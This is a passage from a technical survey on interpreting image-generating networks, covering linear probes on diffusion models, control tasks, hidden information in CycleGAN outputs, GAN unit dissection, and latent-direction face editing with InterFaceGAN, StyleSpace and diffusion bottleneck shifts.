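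Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used the same kind of probe on Stable Diffusion v1, also a text-to-image model, but fitted a separate probe for each layer and step. They trained the probes on 16 self-attention layers over 15 steps to predict whether a pixel belongs to a foreground object and how far away it is. The labels came from running two existing networks on the finished pictures, TRACER for the foreground and MiDaS for depth.

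They generated 1,000 pictures and discarded those that were distorted, violent or sexual, had no depth (such as black-and-white comic art) or had no foreground object that TRACER could find. That left 246 for training and 371 for testing. A depth probe has at most 1,280 weights, so it had much less opportunity to learn depth estimation itself than Guo and Xu's add-on, which trained on 3 million pairs.

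Chen and colleagues scored foreground predictions with the Dice coefficient, twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of their sizes. At the last step, probes on the second half of the U-Net averaged a Dice coefficient of 0.85 and had a depth error of 0.47. On a copy of the network with random weights, the best probes had a Dice coefficient of only 0.30 and a depth error of 0.95.

Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, while the picture still looked like noise. In one example, the probe outlined the object at the second step, when TRACER could find nothing in the partly denoised picture. The probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, but MiDaS could not recover the room's depth until step 11.

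The U-Net works on a compressed picture, which a separate network, the autoencoder, decodes into pixels. Chen and colleagues also probed the autoencoder to test whether the compressed picture already contained the depth information. At step 5, the autoencoder probe had a Dice score of 0.15, against 0.84 for the U-Net probe. By step 15 its score had risen to 0.71 for the foreground, but its depth error was still 0.84. So the U-Net's activations held depth in a linearly readable form that the compressed picture lacked.

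In an editing model, the same early readability would be much weaker evidence, since the reference image already contains the depth.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a foreground mask shifted by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. The foreground of the new pictures overlapped the shifted mask with a median Dice of 0.69. The original pictures scored 0.46 against the same masks, because the objects are large enough to partly overlap them without moving. The object therefore usually moved, though often not exactly to the mask's position.

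### Where the model settles what the prompt leaves open

Zaleska and colleagues aimed to find the layers in which Stable Diffusion determines details that the prompt doesn't mention. They compared cross-attention layers, where positions in the image take in information from the prompt, with self-attention layers, where those positions exchange information with one another. Earlier work had mostly targeted cross-attention to change what a model generates.

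Probes for gender were clearly more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention, with a peak near the middle of the U-Net. Zaleska and colleagues attribute the difference to cross-attention having no gender information to pass on when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Self-attention can make details in different parts of the image consistent, such as hairstyle and lipstick.

To test whether these layers determine gender, Zaleska and colleagues shifted activations along the probes' directions and measured how far the gender split was from even (0 is even, 0.71 is all one gender). Shifting them after self-attention reduced this distance from 0.564 to 0.085, while shifting them after cross-attention reduced it only to 0.365.

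The layers with the best probes are less special than this suggests. In SDXL, a larger model, the prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually produces Trump, Obama or Biden. Pushing toward Obama at the 20 layers with the best probes, out of 70, produced Obama in 83 of 100 pictures, compared with 51 when pushing at 20 random layers. Some of those pictures may have shown Obama without the push, but the choice of president still seems to be spread over much of the network, with some layers mattering more.

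The probes were also weak in the early steps, so Zaleska and colleagues only intervened after step 15. Gender may already be set by then, since *Strike a POSE* (2026) finds that the picture often keeps the gender prompted for in the early, noisy steps. Those steps fix the layout, which an average over all positions detects poorly.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

All of these probes predict labels from activations. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff, 2026) instead studies whether a linear map can use the activations for a photograph of a car to predict the activations for the same car with its headlights on.

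The probed networks are vision backbones, which turn a picture into features for other tasks and don't generate pictures themselves. Two of them, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, were trained to classify, and the third, DINOv3, was trained without labels. The image editor Qwen-Image-Edit was used only to make the pairs. It edited car photographs from a set of 16,185 to turn on the headlights, paint the rims red, make the body bright blue, remove the side mirrors or add police lights. The pairs also included edits to bedrooms and birds, and simpler changes such as rotation, grayscale and colored squares.

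The map is $\hat{x}' = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the list of activations at one position and $\hat{x}'$ is the prediction for that position after the edit. The same $W$ and $b$ apply at every position in every picture. ConvNeXt's last stage has 9 × 9 positions with 1,024 numbers each. Krey and colleagues compared this map with three more flexible ones, the most flexible of which was a transformer that takes all positions as input at once. To judge the predictions, they turned the predicted activations into pictures with a separate diffusion model and used a vision-language model to check for the edit.

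On ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the linear map was often nearly as good as the transformer. Changing the body or rim color was among the most reliable edits, even though the map has to recolor only the right part. Headlight edits worked in the later stages but were inconsistent in the earliest one. Results for police lights depended heavily on the car and the background. The transformer generally did better when an edit added an object at a particular place. Results for DINOv3 were more erratic.

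A simpler version of the map, which adds the same offset to the activations at every position, $x + \delta$, failed on several edits. Adding a fixed concept direction, as Haas and colleagues did for smiles, is also an offset, so it may fail in the same way. The offset may have failed because a red car and a white car need different changes to become blue. Unlike an offset, a matrix can make the change depend on the starting color. Ridge regression, which needs no iterative training, did about as well as the trained linear map.

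Krey and colleagues claim only that a linear map is often enough to predict the result, and even that claim needs some caution. For whole-picture changes such as rotation and grayscale, the predicted shift in activations pointed in nearly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.87). The match was much worse for local edits such as masking or removing an object. The diffusion model that rebuilds the pictures may also have repaired some poor predictions, and Krey and colleagues say they can't separate its contribution. The vision-language judge's instructions were lenient, since any distinguishable brightening around the headlights counted as headlights on. The results also don't show how Qwen-Image-Edit itself represents headlights.

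### Controls

A probe can score well on held-out images for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Each standard control addresses a different one of these reasons.

A probe may be powerful enough to learn almost anything. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In the control task, each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

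A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could memorize nearly any labeling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, a popular form of regularization, didn't help.

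Shuffling the labels across pictures is a different test, although people often call both "random labels". Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance on new pictures. If it does better, test data has probably leaked into training. Repeated shuffles also show how high a score can get by luck. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of language models, used 200 shuffles. For regression probes, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports the share of the control error that the real probe removes, or 1 − (error ÷ control error), where the control is a probe trained on shuffled labels. Chen and colleagues used an untrained network as the control instead, but the same formula gives 1 − 0.47/0.95 for their depth probe, which means it removed about half of the control error.

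A proper control task for pictures needs something that recurs across pictures, as words recur across sentences. CelebA has about 20 photographs per celebrity, so a researcher could give each celebrity a random label and test the probe on other photographs of the same people. If the probe did well, a probe for "bald" might also be recognizing individuals. When faces are aligned, the probe could also use position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in text by giving everything at the same position in the sequence the same random label. The same control should work for positions in a picture.

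Low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a control task may be easy because the activations make word identity easy to read. The same would apply to a face model, whose activations may well identify the person.

Running the probe on an untrained network tests whether the architecture and the probe can produce the score without training. This baseline can be high. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was lower on the untrained network (20.6 versus 31.4), which suggests that the probe relied more on recognizing words there. An image-to-image model with random weights could also set a high baseline, because it would pass along much of its input.

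Chen and colleagues' untrained Dice score of 0.30 was low, but guessing can score higher. If foreground objects fill 30% of a picture, marking every pixel as foreground gets a Dice score of 0.46.

A probe on the raw pixels shows how well a linear probe can read the attribute from the input without the network. This control matters most for image-to-image models. Generators that start from noise or text have no input image to probe, and Chen and colleagues' test of the autoencoder is about the closest equivalent for them. The pixel probe must keep pixel positions, because averaging over all the pixels leaves only the photograph's overall color. It will also be more accurate on aligned faces than on churches. If a smile probe on the activations is only slightly more accurate than the pixel probe, its accuracy may be due more to how the faces were cropped than to the model.

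*From Behavior to Mechanism* has a version of this control for text. A probe on a large language model predicted an unusual kind of response with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. The same probe on a small model that never gave such responses still reached 0.72, so more than half of the large model's margin over chance (0.5) was available from the prompt.

Even a probe that passes all these tests may be reading information that the model never uses. Elazar and colleagues' answer, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is to remove the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. For a linear probe, removal can mean subtracting the part of the activations that lies along $w$:

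$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

In the two-channel example, removing the probe's direction changes the smiling portrait from $(1.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 1)$. The weighted sum is now zero for this and every other portrait, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. Another probe with different weights might still succeed, so researchers usually fit a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. They then compare the effect on the output with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

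Elazar and colleagues found that a high probe score doesn't mean a language model uses the property for its main task. In a newer example, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that probes could read a problem's difficulty at every layer of the language models it tested. In one of them, pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the probe's readings in later layers but not how long the model reasoned.

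In a U-Net, the researcher would also have to remove the information from the skip connections, or a negative result would prove little.

### Information that a viewer can't see

The output of an image-to-image model can also contain information about the input that no viewer would notice, a problem that none of these controls detects. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports this in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One of its generators turns photographs into maps, and the other turns maps back into photographs.

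In one example, a white roof in the photograph has a pattern of black dots. The roof is plain gray on the generated map, yet the photograph that the second generator makes from this map has the dots in exactly the right places. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank.

The cycle loss encourages the generators to hide details of the photograph in the map. Many photographs that differ in the color of a roof or the position of a tree share the same map, so the generators can only recover such details if the map encodes them.

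Chu and colleagues measured how fragile the signal is by adding noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the recovered photograph nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the recovery. Smooth noise, which varies over a few pixels or more, did little harm. The second generator evidently relied more on the invisible texture than on the visible map.

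In a CycleGAN that turns smiling faces into neutral ones, a probe on the later layers or the output image might detect a smile with high accuracy even though every output face looks neutral. The probe would be reading a stored copy of the input, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model still represents these faces as smiling. Comparing the result with a probe on an untrained network wouldn't reveal the mistake, because CycleGAN learns to store this copy during training.

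A linear probe might not be able to read the signal. Chu and colleagues decoded it with the second generator, which is a deep network. They also pasted a tree onto a photograph in two places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the generator produced a photograph with both trees, so the code is at least roughly additive within a picture. But adding one of the changes to a different map didn't reliably produce a tree. If the code for a tree varies from picture to picture, there may be no single direction for a linear probe to find.

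Because the signal is fragile, a probe on the output can be tested by adding faint noise to the picture or saving it as a JPEG, then running the probe again. If the picture looks the same but the score drops sharply, the probe was probably reading hidden information. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses a more targeted method, filtering out the highest frequencies in a CycleGAN for microscope pictures of cell nuclei. The filter also removes some real detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei, so it would be a poor choice for attributes like stubble or fine wrinkles.

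Labeling the input and output separately also helps show which of the two a probe is tracking. In the smile example, the two labels would match for most portraits, so the informative cases are the faces that were smiling before translation and look neutral to people afterward. If a probe trained on ordinary portraits still classifies those outputs as smiling, it is tracking the input's expression.

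## Units and directions that change an attribute

Researchers use two main interventions to find out what produces an attribute. They switch individual units off and on, or they shift a layer's activations or a latent code along a concept direction. They first used both methods in GANs that generate images from noise, and later applied them to photographs through inversion.

### Matching units to objects

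In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that each generate one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. In these generators, the later layers compute the image from one layer's activations alone, so those activations must contain the information about every tree and door in the output. (This doesn't hold for the bottleneck of a U-Net, because skip connections bypass it.) Bau and colleagues therefore took the presence of this information for granted and investigated whether a few units account for the trees while the rest make little difference.

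The method generates pictures and records one unit's activation map for each. It enlarges the map to the size of the picture and marks every position above a threshold as "on". A segmentation network marks which pixels belong to a tree. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two marked regions, which is the area they share divided by their combined area, as for Xu and Zheng's probes.

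Suppose the unit's map is 2 × 2 and the picture is 4 × 4:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{tree: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Copying each activation into a 2 × 2 block and applying a threshold of 0.5 gives the middle grid. The unit is on at 8 pixels, the tree covers 7, and they share 6. Together they cover 9, so the IoU is 6/9, or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, only the top left block would stay on, and the IoU would fall to 4/7, or 0.57.

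The real score averages over many pictures before dividing:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\text{on}_u \cap \text{mask}_c|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\text{on}_u \cup \text{mask}_c|}$$

If a second picture has no tree but the unit is on at 3 pixels, the score drops from 6/9 to 6/12. Bau and colleagues used a separate set of pictures to choose the threshold for each pair of unit and object, picking the one at which the two masks carried the most information about each other.

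Real scores are much lower than in this example. The best table unit shown, from a dining room generator, has an IoU of 0.34 across tables that differ in color, shape and clutter. A sofa unit from a living room generator has an IoU of 0.29. To count as a match, a unit needed only an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 75%.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against people's judgments. For each of the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living room generator, they collected 5 to 9 annotations describing the patches where the unit was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the annotations used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. Some of the units it missed had no matching class, such as one that was active over the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture. People also mislabeled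 a unit, calling it "sofa" based on the 20 pictures that activated it most, when over 1,000 pictures it was mainly active on ceilings. Naming features from their top few examples is common, but this case shows it can be misleading.

The concepts that units match depend on the layer. In a living room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no matching units, apart from two that tended to respond to the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and parts of objects. From layer 10 on, most matched units responded to materials, edges and colors, so a researcher who looked only at the last few layers would find few units for objects such as sofas.

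The units also depend on the training pictures. A kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. In a generator trained on many classes, what a unit responds to can change with the class. The quality of the generator also matters. When the discriminator also received statistics on how varied each batch of pictures was, the outputs became more realistic and the number of object, part and material types with matching units rose by more than 40%.

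A segmentation network may also mislabel unrealistic images, because they differ from the photographs it was trained on. In an older GAN trained to generate bedrooms, Bau and colleagues found units that matched "sky" and "ground". These matches mostly disappeared when they excluded the units that were most active in unrealistic images. Dissecting an image-to-image model that produces artifacts will probably give similar false matches.

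### Switching units off and on

A unit that is active over trees doesn't necessarily produce them. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off, by setting their activations to zero, and on, by setting them to their average value where the object is present. They measured the average causal effect of a set $U$ on an object $c$:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

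Here $s_c$ is 1 at pixels that the segmentation network assigns to the object and 0 elsewhere, and the averages are taken over pictures and positions. The averages are also divided by how common the object is, so that rare and common objects can be compared.

This measure compares the picture with the units forced on to the picture with them forced off, not to the original. In the 16-pixel example, the tree originally covers 7 pixels. If it covers 14 with the units forced on and 6 with them forced off, the effect before scaling is (14 − 6)/16 = 0.5, even though forcing the units off removed only one pixel of the original tree. These units can add trees, but the original tree hardly depends on them. With image-to-image models, the aim is often to explain an attribute already in the output, so the effect of forcing the units off is worth reporting separately.

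Most objects depend on several units, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, which is too many to test. Bau and colleagues therefore gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, initially in proportion to its IoU score. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

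In a conference room generator, switching off 20 such units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs only got smaller or sparser when their units were switched off. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene. That's plausible, but chairs might instead depend on more units than people do. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they always switched off 20 units.

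Switching off units could also remove defects. A person looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and, in about ten minutes, found 20 units associated with visible artifacts. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off. The random control makes this one of the more convincing interventions in the paper. But the distances were measured on 10,000 pictures in which the artifact units were highly active, so the improvement on typical output would be smaller.

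Forcing units on had less predictable results. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to the same high value at one position in church pictures. A door appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there had been a window or bricks, and it matched the building's size, angle and style. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. They found that the change grew in later layers, peaked at layer 12, and affected layer 14 less near trees and sky than near buildings. They left open how the later layers suppress it. A failed insertion therefore doesn't prove that the units are unrelated to doors, because the result also depends on the surroundings.

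### Directions between labeled faces

Dissection compares a unit's map with an outline, and attributes such as age don't have one. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) instead searched the latent space with InterFaceGAN, which, like HiGAN, fits linear boundaries between latent codes. Their main model was a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, which turns a random code $z$ of 512 numbers into a face.

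They generated 500,000 faces and scored each for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a classifier trained on CelebA's labels. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They fitted a linear support vector machine to 70% of these, which finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In 512 dimensions, this boundary is a hyperplane, and its normal, a unit vector $n$ perpendicular to it, gives the concept direction.

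The method assumes that the attribute score $f$ of the generated face $g(z)$ rises in proportion to the code's signed distance from the boundary:

$$f(g(z)) = \lambda\, n^\top z$$

An edit moves the code by $\alpha$ along the normal, to $z + \alpha n$, and should therefore raise the score by $\lambda\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ should lower it.

These are the percentages of faces that fell on the correct side of the boundary:

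| Test faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out clear cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| The other 480,000 faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The clear cases come from the top and bottom 2% of scores, so the first row is weak evidence about ordinary faces. In the second row, the classifier probably made some of the errors, since many faces are neither clearly old nor clearly young. The eyeglasses figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Shen and colleagues describe glasses as rare in this model's output, so always answering "no" might score higher than 80.1%.

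Moving the codes changed the attributes gradually in both directions, even though the boundaries came from two extreme groups. It also produced poses more extreme than most of those in the training pictures. But the edits had a limited range. For any given direction, fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Beyond about that distance, a gender edit no longer looked like the same person, presumably because the generator had almost never received such codes in training.

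### Removing a second attribute

Editing age in this GAN also tends to make the faces look more male. Shen and colleagues measured such entanglement by the cosine between two attributes' directions and by the correlation between the attributes' scores across the 500,000 generated faces.

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
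| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

If scores were exactly linear in the code, the two columns would be identical, because the 512 numbers in a random code are independent and have the same variance. The columns are close, so the linear model is a decent approximation here. The correlations also resemble those in CelebA-HQ. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) scored its real photographs in *InterFaceGAN* and found that the people with glasses are more often older men. They also found that smiling and gender are correlated in FFHQ, so a smile direction that doesn't affect gender in a model of one face collection may affect it in a model of another.

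To edit attribute 1 without attribute 2, InterFaceGAN subtracts the overlap between their directions, the same correction that Haas and colleagues later applied at a diffusion model's bottleneck:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

The cosine between the age and gender directions is 0.49, so a step of length 1 along the age direction also moves the code 0.49 along the gender direction. Subtracting 0.49 times the gender direction from the age direction removes this movement. The remaining vector moves the code only 1 − 0.49² = 0.76 as far along the original age direction, so it must be multiplied by about 1.3 to produce the same change in age. Holding both gender and glasses fixed requires subtracting the projection onto the plane that contains both directions. Subtracting the two projections one at a time would leave some overlap, because the gender and glasses directions are not perpendicular.

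In the examples, the corrected direction aged a woman without turning her into a man, and added glasses without changing age or gender. But in one picture, some of the hair blended into the background. Hair is correlated with gender in these faces, so holding gender fixed also affected the hair.

The correction can't help when the directions are already perpendicular, as in StyleGAN, because there is almost no overlap to subtract. This GAN first converts $z$ into a second code, $w$. Shen and colleagues found that attributes were easier to separate in $w$ and that nearly all directions there were perpendicular, yet moving $w$ along the age direction still added glasses. Their explanation is that the age direction itself included glasses, in a form unrelated to the separate direction for glasses. A small cosine therefore doesn't guarantee that two attributes will stay separate in the picture,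 and scoring the edited images is a more reliable check.

Shen, Yang and colleagues changed one attribute at a time in 2,000 generated faces and measured how the scores for other attributes changed. In the Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, while raising age barely affected the glasses score. The cosine between two attribute directions is symmetric, so it can't reveal this kind of one-sided effect.

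StyleGAN feeds the code to all 18 of its layers, so they also edited it a few layers at a time. Moving the code along the gender direction only in layers 2 and 3 raised the gender score by 0.44, nearly as much as moving it in every layer (0.45). Pose depended mostly on layers 0 and 1. The smile depended on more layers. Its score rose by 0.32 with edits to layers 2 and 3 alone, by 0.24 with edits to layers 4 and 5, and by 0.50 with edits to every layer. Layers 8 to 17 had almost no effect on any of the five attributes. Smile edits changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face recognition network. In $w$, the identity distance was 0.21 for smile edits and 0.40 for gender edits.

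### Single style channels

An InterFaceGAN direction generally changes all 512 numbers of a code at once. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked for finer controls in StyleGAN2, a later version that also generates from noise. Before each layer, StyleGAN2 uses $w$ to compute one number per channel, which scales that channel's effect. StyleSpace is the space of all these numbers, called style channels. A generator of 1024 × 1024 face images has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 act on activation maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colors.

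One study compared latent spaces by labeling generated faces with 40 CelebA classifiers and testing how well the numbers in each latent code predicted the attributes. Disentanglement is high if each number relates to at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute relates to at most one number. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Latent space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
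| Random code $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Second code $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 |

These scores come from only the most positive and most negative 2% of faces for each attribute, so they describe clear cases, as do InterFaceGAN's high accuracies.

They located channels much as dissection does, but with gradients. For each channel, they computed which parts of the picture would change if the channel's value changed slightly, and compared that area with regions such as hair or mouth. This is closer to a causal test than matching activations, since it measures the output's response. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 map channels (31%) were local, meaning they consistently affected the same region over 1,000 pictures. The share was 15% for a car model and 8% for a bedroom model. This may be because a bed's position varies more between pictures than a mouth's, but the models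 also differ in resolution, and the segmentation networks differ in their classes. None of the 3,040 color channels was local.

Finding the channel for a chosen attribute takes fewer labels than InterFaceGAN, which needed 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative faces. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman took faces that have the attribute and measured how far each channel's value was from its average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. They ranked each channel by the mean of these differences divided by their spread:

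$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

A channel ranks high if it is unusual in the same way in every example. In a test on sideburns, smiles and gray hair, the top five channels included a correct one more than 92% of the time when the search used 20 examples and only channels in the relevant region.

With larger sets of 1,000 examples, they checked 26 attributes. They examined the 30 top-ranked channels for each attribute by eye, and for 16 attributes they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. Gender, black hair and gray hair each had exactly one such channel. Bangs and receding hairlines had several, each for a different hairstyle. They found no such channel for the other 10 attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Unreliable labels may explain the result for high cheekbones, since the annotators who rechecked CelebA disagreed about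 that attribute on half of the pictures.

The single channels also caused fewer side effects than InterFaceGAN's directions. For the same change in gender, gray hair or lipstick, classifiers measured smaller average changes in the other attributes. InterFaceGAN's gray hair edit added wrinkles, for example, and its lipstick edit sometimes changed who the person appeared to be. But the comparison covered only attributes for which all three methods had found controls, so it leaves out attributes that no single channel controls.

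### Shifting a diffusion model's bottleneck

A diffusion model computes new activations at every denoising step, so an edit has to specify both the direction of the shift and the steps at which to apply it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* notes that editing the noisy picture directly can distort the result. Kwon and colleagues instead shifted the bottleneck activations $h_t$, using the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp).

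An ordinary step of the deterministic sampler has two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

$\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate, $P_t$ is the current guess at the finished picture, and $D_t$ puts back the right amount of noise for the next step. Asyrp computes $\epsilon$ twice, once with the normal $h_t$ and once with a shifted $h_t + \Delta h_t$, and uses the estimate from the shifted one only in $P_t$.

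The asymmetry matters because $\epsilon$ has a minus sign in $P_t$ and a plus sign in $D_t$, so a shift that changes $\epsilon$ in both has opposite effects that nearly cancel. In a step from $\alpha_t = 0.50$ to $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$, each unit of change in $\epsilon$ changes the $P_t$ term by −0.72 and the $D_t$ term by +0.69, for a net change of −0.03. When the shift applies to $P_t$ alone, the net change is −0.72, about 25 times as large.

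Haas and colleagues found that Asyrp isn't necessary. Shifting both parts also changes the attribute, though less strongly, and needs one pass through the U-Net per step instead of two. Small changes evidently add up, since each step starts from the result of the last.

To edit a photograph, Asyrp first inverts it to noise. It then denoises in three stages, described in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026). In the first stage, it applies the shift from the starting noise down to a chosen step. In the second, it denoises without the shift. In the third, it adds a little random noise at each step, which improves fine detail. Kwon and colleagues chose the boundaries between stages by measuring how strongly an interval can edit the picture and how poor the picture still is at a given step.

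The shift is learned through training, with CLIP supplying the target. The diffusion model's weights stay frozen, but *ReMix* (2025) still lists the training time as a drawback. Kwon and colleagues report that h-space is homogeneous, meaning that the same shift has much the same effect on different pictures, and linear, meaning that scaling a shift scales its effect. If these properties hold, one direction per attribute is enough. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the same homogeneity to find, without labels, directions that work across pictures, but they describe the linearity of h-space as local.

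*Boundary Guided Learning-Free Semantic Control with Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced BoundaryDiffusion, which applies InterFaceGAN's idea to diffusion models without training an additional network. *ColorwAI* (2024), a study of recoloring textile designs, describes the method as fitting a boundary between examples with and without the attribute, then moving perpendicular to it. "Learning-free" is therefore a slight exaggeration, since fitting the boundary is itself a small supervised problem.

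BoundaryDiffusion uses two boundaries for each attribute, one for the bottleneck activations and one for the noisy image. He and colleagues used it as a baseline for CASL and applied it at noise level 500, roughly halfway through the usual 1,000. Asyrp repeats its shift over an interval of steps, while BoundaryDiffusion intervenes at a single step. If one intervention is enough to produce a smile, the later steps must preserve the change without further intervention.

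Zhu, Wu and colleagues' BoundaryDiffusion project page shows smiles both added and removed, next to results from Asyrp on randomly selected pictures. Removing a smile comes closer to testing whether the model was using the direction than adding one does, but a full test would also need a random shift of the same size.

### The cost of inverting a photograph

All of these directions come from pictures that a model generated or from codes that it handles well. A photograph has to be inverted into a code before it can be edited. The reconstruction from that code may not match the photograph, and the code may be in a region where the direction has a different effect than it does on generated pictures.

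When Shen and colleagues inverted photographs into the Progressive GAN, the reconstructions often looked like other people, and an East Asian face was reconstructed with a Western appearance. The training pictures contained too few faces like the input. InterFaceGAN could still edit these reconstructions, so an edit can succeed even when the face no longer matches the one in the photograph. Inversion into StyleGAN worked much better when the researchers fitted a separate code for each layer.

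Fitting more numbers doesn't solve the problem, though. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman inverted photographs into $w$, into a separate $w$ for each layer, and into the style channels. The reconstructions were most accurate with the style channels and least accurate with a single $w$, but the order was reversed for how natural later edits looked. A fit with thousands of free numbers can match a photograph using values that the generator would never produce together from a random code, and a direction learned from random codes may then cause artifacts. As a compromise, they trained an encoder to predict the style channels from a picture, then refined the prediction with 50 steps of optimization instead of the few thousand needed for a full fit.

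This complicates attribution, because when a smile edit fails on a photograph, the direction may be wrong, or it may work for the codes the generator normally receives but not for this photograph's code. Running the same edit on generated faces helps distinguish these cases. Diffusion models can in principle be inverted more accurately than GANs, but the drift under guidance shows that they have a similar problem.

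Shen, Yang and colleagues also tried to avoid inversion. They used InterFaceGAN to generate 10,000 pairs of faces before and after an edit, then trained pix2pixHD, a successor of pix2pix, to turn one into the other. The resulting image-to-image model takes a photograph directly. It preserved identity better than inversion with an encoder, and it could add a mustache to men after training only on women turned into men. It did worse on smiles than on glasses or gender, which Shen and colleagues attributed to the lips having to move. They ruled out pose for the same reason. The trained network has its own activations, so it may not represent glasses along a direction like the one that generated its training pairs.

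### One unit, one direction or several

Not every attribute has its own unit. In the living room generator, 65 of 512 units in one layer matched sofas, and the church doors involved 20 units. StyleSpace comes closest to one unit per attribute, with a single channel for 16 of 26 attributes. But these channels are scaling factors found by searching through thousands, in a GAN designed so that each channel can be controlled separately.

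Assuming one direction per attribute is weaker than assuming one unit, since a direction can combine any number of units. It is harder to test, because a linear probe can work well even when the assumption is false. In a layer with two units, for example, neutral faces might have activations (0, 0), closed-mouth smiles (1, 0) and open grins (0, 1). A linear probe can separate the smiling faces from the neutral ones perfectly. But if both smiles are equally common, the average smile direction points to (0.5, 0.5). Moving a neutral face along it gives a mixture of the two smiles, and moving it further gives (1, 1), which matches neither. A yes-or-no label can't reveal that the smiles have separate directions, because it treats them as the same.

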